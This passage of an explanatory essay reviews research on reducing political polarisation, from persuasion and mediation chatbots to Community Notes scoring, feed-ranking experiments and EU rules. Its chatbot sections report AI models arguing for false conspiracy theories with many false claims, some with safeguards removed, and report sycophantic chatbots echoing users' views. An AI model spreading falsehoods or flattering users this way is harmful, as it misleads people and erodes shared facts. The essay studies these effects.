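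A well-prepared person could presumably do the same, but few people can recall the relevant facts about a wide range of theories and stay calm while a stranger rejects those facts. Methods other than rebuttal may work too. The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) asked people to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory, and this weakened their belief.

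### An ally who disagrees, an opponent who agrees

Correcting someone's belief about an event doesn't necessarily change how they feel about the other party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to study those feelings directly in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. People's opinions usually match their party's, so a Democrat who talks to a Republican is nearly always talking to someone who disagrees with her. A chatbot, however, can play a Republican who agrees with her about tariffs.

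In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their view on an issue they cared about. Each then had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which played a member of their own party or the other party and agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers used conversations with a member of the same party who agreed as the baseline, because people mostly talk politics with people like that.

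Compared with that baseline, an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 degrees on the feeling thermometer, mostly because people felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 degrees, but mainly because people cooled towards their own party, and whether that is an improvement is debatable. An opponent who disagreed also appeared to reduce affective polarisation, by 3.0 degrees, but that effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Participants may have found the chatbot nicer than they expected, since it was instructed to stay civil.

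People's beliefs about the parties changed more than their feelings did. After talking to a chatbot playing an opponent who agreed with them, participants placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own view on a 100-point scale. This probably made their beliefs more accurate, because people tend to overestimate how far apart the parties are, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. The agreeing Republican was also invented, and a chatbot could just as easily persuade someone that a rare opinion is common.

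Participants' own opinions on the issue did not measurably change. At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had gone, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have more of them. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a tool for studying how contact works, not as a treatment, which seems right given how quickly the effects faded.

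### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

A chatbot can also mediate between people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 5,734 people in Britain. People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software treated the predicted rankings as votes to choose which drafts to show the group. Members criticised the winning draft, and the first model revised it.

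Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. The mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that software can replace a skilled mediator. The revised statements gave weight to objectors' views while still reflecting the majority's. Members' views on the questions also moved closer together.

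So issue polarisation fell within these groups, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment people's feelings changed but their opinions did not. The DeepMind experiments did not test whether people came to like supporters of another party more. The system also did not check facts, so if a group began with a shared mistake, its final statement could have been well written and still repeated that mistake.

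### A few models for millions of people

All these chatbots had special instructions. Some people, including the Financial Times' data editor, have the more ambitious hope that ordinary chatbots will have a similar effect.

The argument for chatbots is that they give people more similar and more accurate information than feeds do. A feed shows each person different posts and favours whatever gets a reaction, so someone spreading false claims can reach more people than an expert. Chatbots come from a handful of companies, which train them on much the same books, articles and websites. Those companies lose customers and face lawsuits if their products give bad information, so they have reasons to care about accuracy that the author of a viral post lacks. A chatbot can also explain expert opinion patiently, in words that suit the person asking, and answer objections that a newspaper article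 would not address. If a Democrat in Oregon and a Republican in Texas both ask whether a vaccine is safe, they should get about the same answer, and it should be close to what a doctor would tell them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe what might follow if AI persuaded people of true claims more easily than of false ones. People would again agree on basic facts, false beliefs would lose ground and public debate would improve.

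Some evidence suggests that chatbots can move both Democrats and Republicans towards expert views. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 discuss beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigration takes jobs from citizens one for one. Of the people first recruited, 93 per cent held at least one of six such beliefs. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with declines in both parties. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the economists' view, so the result shows what a source used by both parties could do if it took the experts' side.

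One objection is that people who share a source also share its mistakes. Suppose three friends each look up a fact in a separate source, and each source is wrong one time in ten. All three will be wrong together only once in a thousand, and otherwise at least one of them will have the right answer and can question the others' mistakes. If all three ask the same chatbot and it is also wrong one time in ten, they will be wrong together a hundred times as often, and their agreement will make the mistake look well established.

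How much this matters depends on the error rate, which differs between products. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. This weakens the convergence argument, because many more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot about politics.

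Another objection is that convergence could remove disagreements worth having. Economists can estimate how rent control affects housing supply, but whether a tenant's security is worth a smaller supply is partly a question of values. A chatbot that treats support for rent control as a misconception may present a difference in values as a factual error. Boissin and colleagues warn that models learn mainly from English-language and Western text and may underrepresent other perspectives. Experts are also sometimes wrong, and they find out partly because someone persists with an unpopular idea. A chatbot can describe a minority view when asked, but the user has to know that there is one to ask about.

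Unequal trust is probably the most serious difficulty. Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources slanted against their party. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. It reduced the correction by 28 per cent, and people argued back more, but most of the effect survived. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. If one party's leaders keep telling supporters that chatbots are biased, the same answer will move the two parties' supporters by different amounts, and they could end up further apart than they started.

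People's existing beliefs also affect how much they trust chatbots. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Dandan Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to assess claims about climate change. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find its answers more credible. People who distrust the main chatbots can switch to one whose answers they find more agreeable, and then they no longer share a source with those who use the main ones.

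### Reddit after ChatGPT

If chatbots were already bringing people together, it might show in what people write online. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored each comment's political slant by how closely its wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

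Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30 per cent of that side. Authors near the centre moved slightly left. But the comments also became less toxic and less hostile, by about enough to move a typical comment into the mildest fifth.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first change to sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced shared views between allies more than it softened disagreement between opponents. The shift towards the extremes was concentrated among people who had rarely commented before, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help.

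The fall in hostility is harder to attribute to chatbots, because it also appeared in comments that people seem to have written unaided. Wang and colleagues suggest that politer AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the whole forum. Something else could have calmed it at around the same time, although they tested for the effects of the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on the platform. They also had to guess which comments were AI-assisted, using clues such as length and predictability. Politer comments also don't show that people felt less hostile, since someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an angry reply may be just as angry after posting it.

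These comments mostly show how people used chatbots to express their views, while the convergence argument is about learning from them. The same person can do both, for example by getting a sound answer about inflation from a chatbot and later having it sharpen a one-sided comment on the subject.

### The same skill, for either side

A chatbot's ability to answer someone's particular doubts is just as useful to a person who wants to create doubts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the chatbot's checkable claims that another AI system rated clearly false.

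| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for (%) | False claims when arguing against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

When the chatbot was not instructed to be accurate, the truth had no clear advantage on average. People also found the chatbot more collaborative when it misled them than when it corrected them, and trusted AI more afterwards. The misleading chatbot supported a theory they already found plausible, so this looks like another case of people preferring agreement. Arguing against a theory did produce more very large changes, with 16 per cent of people moving by at least 40 points compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment.

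Instructing the model in a sentence or two to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left the corrections almost intact. Even with that instruction, the model still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points when it argued for them, presumably in part by choosing true but misleading facts. The safeguards in ordinary GPT-4o had achieved almost nothing, but a later model, GPT-5.2, nearly always refused to promote the theories. Developers can therefore reduce the harm, but a campaign or government that runs its own model can leave the instruction out.

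People have a reason to use chatbots' persuasive skill for one side in an election. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

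*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Telling a model to use many facts and pieces of evidence raised its persuasive effect from about 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion also helped, and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of true claims, so the result doesn't prove that falsehoods persuade better than facts.

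*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared 2025 models with real campaign material. Conversations with four models increased the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement increased it by 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8). On the minimum wage, the models shifted the views of 13.6 per cent of people and an advertisement about 5.9 per cent, though the second figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

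These numbers look far bigger than Lin's, partly because the scale is different. Chen, Kalla and Le counted anyone who went from neutral to mild agreement as fully persuaded. People also hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on tuition fees. The comparison with the advertisement isn't quite equal either, since the video lasted a minute at most while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. In Chen, Kalla and Le's data, the instruction to rely on information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so Hackenburg and colleagues' method does not work for every model. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with people instead of advertisements and found the AI more persuasive.

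Accuracy alone would not make such a chatbot even-handed. A political party could run one that corrects only the false claims that hurt the party. Everything it told people would be true, and its users would become better informed. If the other party did the same, each side's voters would lose the errors that hurt their own party and keep the rest.

### Who starts the conversation

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can only influence people who talk to it. In nearly all these experiments, researchers recruited people to do so, and in many they instructed the chatbot to contradict the participants. Outside a study, someone who thinks the 2020 election was stolen has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will disagree, and if they do open ChatGPT, they may ask for the best evidence of fraud.

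If a conversation with a chatbot lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 17 points, but only one believer in twenty has such a conversation, average belief among believers falls by less than a point. The believers who have these conversations may also be the ones who already had doubts.

In the original study, people who trusted AI and public institutions more were more open to correction. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, however, belief fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points or so. Distrustful people can therefore change their minds once they are talking to a chatbot, but getting them to start is harder. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced people's willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20 SD, and a politician can easily repeat such a warning every week.

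Corrections might still reach people who never ask for them. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after talking to a chatbot. The posts improved greatly when the chatbot had argued against a theory, but changed little when it had argued for one. If real posts followed the same pattern, a believer who would never consult a chatbot could see the correction in a post by a relative who had, provided the post ranked high enough in the believer's feed.

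## Whether feeds can be redesigned to reduce division

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. An engagement-based feed can promote a post because an opponent replied angrily, whereas a bridging-based feed would promote it only if opponents approved of it. X uses this principle in Community Notes, its system for correcting misleading posts. Researchers have also tested related methods on whole feeds and have found small benefits so far.

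### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers on X write notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In a simple vote, the side with more raters could push its own notes through, so X fits a model to all the ratings instead. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the main formula:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

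A viewpoint is a number, for example −1 for someone on the left and +1 for someone on the right. X's software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking about their politics, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar numbers. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and raises the predicted rating. The helpfulness score therefore measures approval that shared politics does not explain.

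To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks. Suppose three left-leaning people and one right-leaning person rate two notes, and the average rating plus the rater's generosity comes to 0.4 for each person.

| | Ratings from the left | Rating from the right | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
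| Note A | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Note B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Three of the four raters found each note helpful, but only Note B passes. Note A fails because politics accounts for nearly all of its support. The model predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 from the one on the right.

Four ratings would not be enough in practice, because the model pulls each helpfulness score towards zero, as if the note had started with about nine extra ratings that were no better than expected. If everything else in the model stayed the same, Note B would need 108 ratings with the same mix of opinions to reach 0.40, while a note that everyone found helpful would need 18.

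### Most notes never appear

X published about 11 per cent of the notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Laprevotte puts the share at 6 per cent for Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025. Some unpublished notes are wrong or unnecessary, but many lack raters. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on helpfulness, and a third had good enough ratings but too few.

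The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, but people still have to rate them. Smaller languages have even less coverage. According to *Community Notes* (2025), 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no note that raters found helpful.

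Notes also arrive late. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median successful note took 6.2 hours from writing to approval, and the mean was 21.7 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes are in place by the time a post has had roughly half the attention it will ever get.

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Other studies found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. But notes have typically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining engagement, it reduces the total by only about 10 per cent.

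X could publish notes sooner by asking for less evidence. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. In a replay of past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes, and randomly chosen raters liked them about as much as the notes only X's system published. The rule also made it harder for a hostile account to block a note, but it let five coordinated accounts push through 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted, up from 4 per cent.

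Waiting for both sides to agree can also keep an accurate note from ever appearing if one side refuses to accept it. These studies measure accuracy and sharing, so they do not show whether notes make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues' Prosocial Ranking Challenge did measure dislike. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A feed has to rank new posts before many people have voted on them, so the researchers mostly used software to assess each post's text.

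They chose three of the five rankings through a competition among researchers. They chose the other two themselves, using software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the study.

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if Jigsaw's software detected reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved items down for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
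- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed, mainly with posts that the language model GPT-4o found politically surprising. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others on such issues that GPT-4o-mini expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
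- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests. These made up at most 15 per cent of the feed.

The table shows the difference between each ranking and the platforms' own. An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
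|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

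### A small fall in dislike

Across all five rankings, the researchers' index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but the interval runs from a narrowing of 3 degrees to a tiny widening. This change could therefore be due to chance, as could the separate changes in warmth towards each party.

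All five estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the rankings share a control group, so these are not five independent tests. The researchers also examined about ten main outcomes and did not report adjusting for the number. Chance would produce a change in the index this large about one time in forty, which is weaker evidence when about ten outcomes were tested.

Only Add News and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down detectably reduced polarisation on their own. Diverse Approval, the ranking most like Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect. Its software predicted what each party would like instead of counting real votes, and the researchers had not systematically tested those predictions. The differences between the rankings could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that bridging fails. But it supports moving toxic posts down or adding news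 more than it supports promoting bridging posts alone.

Participants reported trusting people in general slightly more, by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no detectable overall effect on wellbeing, empathy with opponents, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for it, or news knowledge. Even Add News did not improve participants' knowledge of the news.

The effect on news knowledge may have differed by party, which the overall result would not show. Among participants who were not Democrats, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations. This was one of about two dozen subgroup comparisons, so the fall may be due to chance. But a redesign that left one party knowing less about events would damage shared understanding even if it reduced dislike.

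Democrats and Democratic leaners made up 62 per cent of participants, but the estimated fall in polarisation was similar for Democrats and everyone else. Dropout is a bigger concern because only 40 per cent of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. Dropout was similar across the rankings, however. Participants also used the three platforms for an average of only eight or nine minutes a day in the browser where the extension worked.

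### What the platforms would lose

The paper's headline figures show that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 per cent) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11 per cent), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11 per cent). The percentages are relative to the time participants spent on each site in the browser.

The figures may not cover all five rankings, because they are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. A simple average of the five separate estimates would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, so the gain on X may be much smaller than the headline figure.

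Stray and colleagues conclude that less division need not conflict with a business built on engagement. Neither of the two rankings that reduced polarisation on their own detectably changed the total time people spent on the three platforms, which gives this conclusion some support. But both rankings reduced time spent on Facebook, and Meta earns nothing when people spend more time on X. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for X and doubtful for Facebook. Even for X the evidence is mixed, because people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment spent somewhat less time there when they saw less hostility.

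People also reported slightly worse experiences. For each platform, the survey asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. The researchers suggest that negative news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have displaced some posts that users valued.

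*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real opportunity to test the rankings on users and improve them first. A company could do that over many rounds. Add News is still an awkward case because it had the largest estimated effects on both polarisation and reported experience.

### If a whole platform changed

The researchers expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. They reason that it would also work on phones, that users who became less polarised would share posts that are less polarising, and that politicians and journalists would adapt to a feed that rewarded constructive posts.

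The argument about phones is the strongest because it requires only that people respond to a ranking in much the same way on a small screen. If the effect were three times as large, the feeling thermometer gap would narrow by about 4.5 degrees, or about seven and a half years of the average increase in the United States.

Posters' reactions are harder to predict, as Facebook found when some political parties responded to its 2018 change with more attacks. Software that scores text also gives posters something new to exploit. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped that measure after finding that it mostly detected long comments. On a real platform, some posters might have noticed this and padded their posts.

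Redesigned rankings have a smaller effect than other attempts to reduce dislike, but they can run indefinitely, which is the stronger part of Stray and colleagues' argument. The team cites a review in which the other attempts, mostly one-off exercises, narrowed the gap between the parties by an average of 5.4 degrees, but there are serious doubts about how long those effects last. Some of the team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky, where another group has already tested a redesigned feed. People who choose these feeds will differ from people whom researchers assign to one, so the feeds may provide better evidence of whether such rankings are popular than of whether they reduce dislike.

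### When agreement is not the same as accuracy

People can also move closer together by adopting the same mistake. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested separately how rankings affected agreement and accuracy. A longer account of the experiment appeared in 2026. First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

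Another 995 people stated their beliefs, read three of the posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five feeds. One showed random posts, one showed the posts with the most votes of any kind, and one showed the posts that the reader's own side had liked most. The bridging feed showed the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative approval. The fifth, which the researchers called "intelligence-based", showed posts that the other side liked and the reader's own side had tended to pass over.

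To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and measured how much the spread of their opinions had changed. A bridging group did better than a group with the own-side feed 65 per cent of the time, but it did better than a group shown random posts just 35 per cent of the time. This may be because this version of bridging looked only at balance, so a post liked by ten people on each side would rank above one with 200 liberal and 150 conservative votes.

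For the forecasts, the "intelligence-based" feed improved the group's average judgement more than random posts in 67 per cent of comparisons. But it did worse in 83 per cent of comparisons with the feed of posts that had the most votes of any kind, although readers rated that feed the least civil. With only three forecasts, a ranking can appear to improve judgement because it happened to favour posts on the side that turned out to be right. The researchers acknowledge that the results varied greatly by topic.

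The feed of posts that the reader's own side had liked did worst on average for both agreement and accuracy, yet its readers found their posts more insightful than readers of the other feeds found theirs. This resembles the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots. It also suggests that a company that promotes posts users say taught them something could promote posts that mislead them.

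The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) quotes Lorenz-Spreen's warning that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform". The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* suggests that regulation may be necessary because platforms might not adopt such algorithms voluntarily.

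### Choosing a feed, and the law

Governments could require platforms to offer a choice of feeds instead of prescribing a ranking. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. But among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred the algorithmic feed and 38 per cent the chronological one. An optional chronological feed may therefore appeal least to the people who spend the most time on ranked feeds.

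The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. A chronological feed of followed accounts meets this requirement, and a list of the most popular posts could too. Platforms do not have to make this version the default. The Act also requires them to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, and this duty could apply to how they rank posts more broadly.

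Letting users choose their feed does little if the app keeps undoing their choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, instead of returning them to the ranked one when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The fine did not concern X's ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its recommender systems, including the move to ranking based on Grok.

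These rules give people more control, which may be enough to justify them, but experiments give little reason to expect them to reduce polarisation. Facebook users who spent three months on a chronological feed did not become less polarised, and X users who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. The Commission's power to make platforms reduce risks could matter more if it led them to test new rankings and publish the results.

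Most Democrats and most Republicans also want more government rules for social media companies (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*). The poll covered companies' conduct generally, including age checks for children, so it doesn't show that people want a government to influence which political posts they see.

### Who decides what is divisive

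Any redesign gives someone the power to decide which conflicts are harmful. Had social media existed in 1960, a post demanding an end to racial segregation would have won little approval from white Southerners, and a feed that promoted only what both sides liked might have shown it to few people. Software that ranks moral outrage lower could also hide a victim's angry post about police violence. Politicians in power would benefit from a ranking that treats criticism of them as divisive.

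Social media companies already influence political debate by ranking posts. When X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, it helps decide which arguments people see, even if nobody there considers that a political decision. A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours people who post constantly. Somebody therefore has to choose a ranking, but people may reasonably prefer a company that wants their attention to one that wants to improve their attitudes. St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies already have too much political power.

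Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it, and that they relied on existing measures of dislike, empathy and support for violence. That aim is sensible for an experiment with volunteers, but it does not settle who should set the ranking weights for millions of people who have not volunteered. In their study, the researchers and Jigsaw chose which qualities counted as bridging.

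Community Notes handles this better, because X publishes the code and data, and users' ratings determine which notes appear, so nobody at X has to call a particular note divisive. Still, X sets the 0.40 threshold and decides who may rate. The main model also places everyone on a single line between two poles, which gives less protection to people whose disagreements do not fit that line, such as a religious minority at odds with both parties.

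The objection is weaker when the method only adds material. Add News hid nothing, although someone still had to choose the 95 outlets, and the outlets' posts pushed other posts further down. The objection is also weaker when users can choose among rankings from different organisations, as they can on Bluesky. But users who enjoy fighting with the other party can then keep a feed full of angry posts, and their own posts may be the ones that anger others most.
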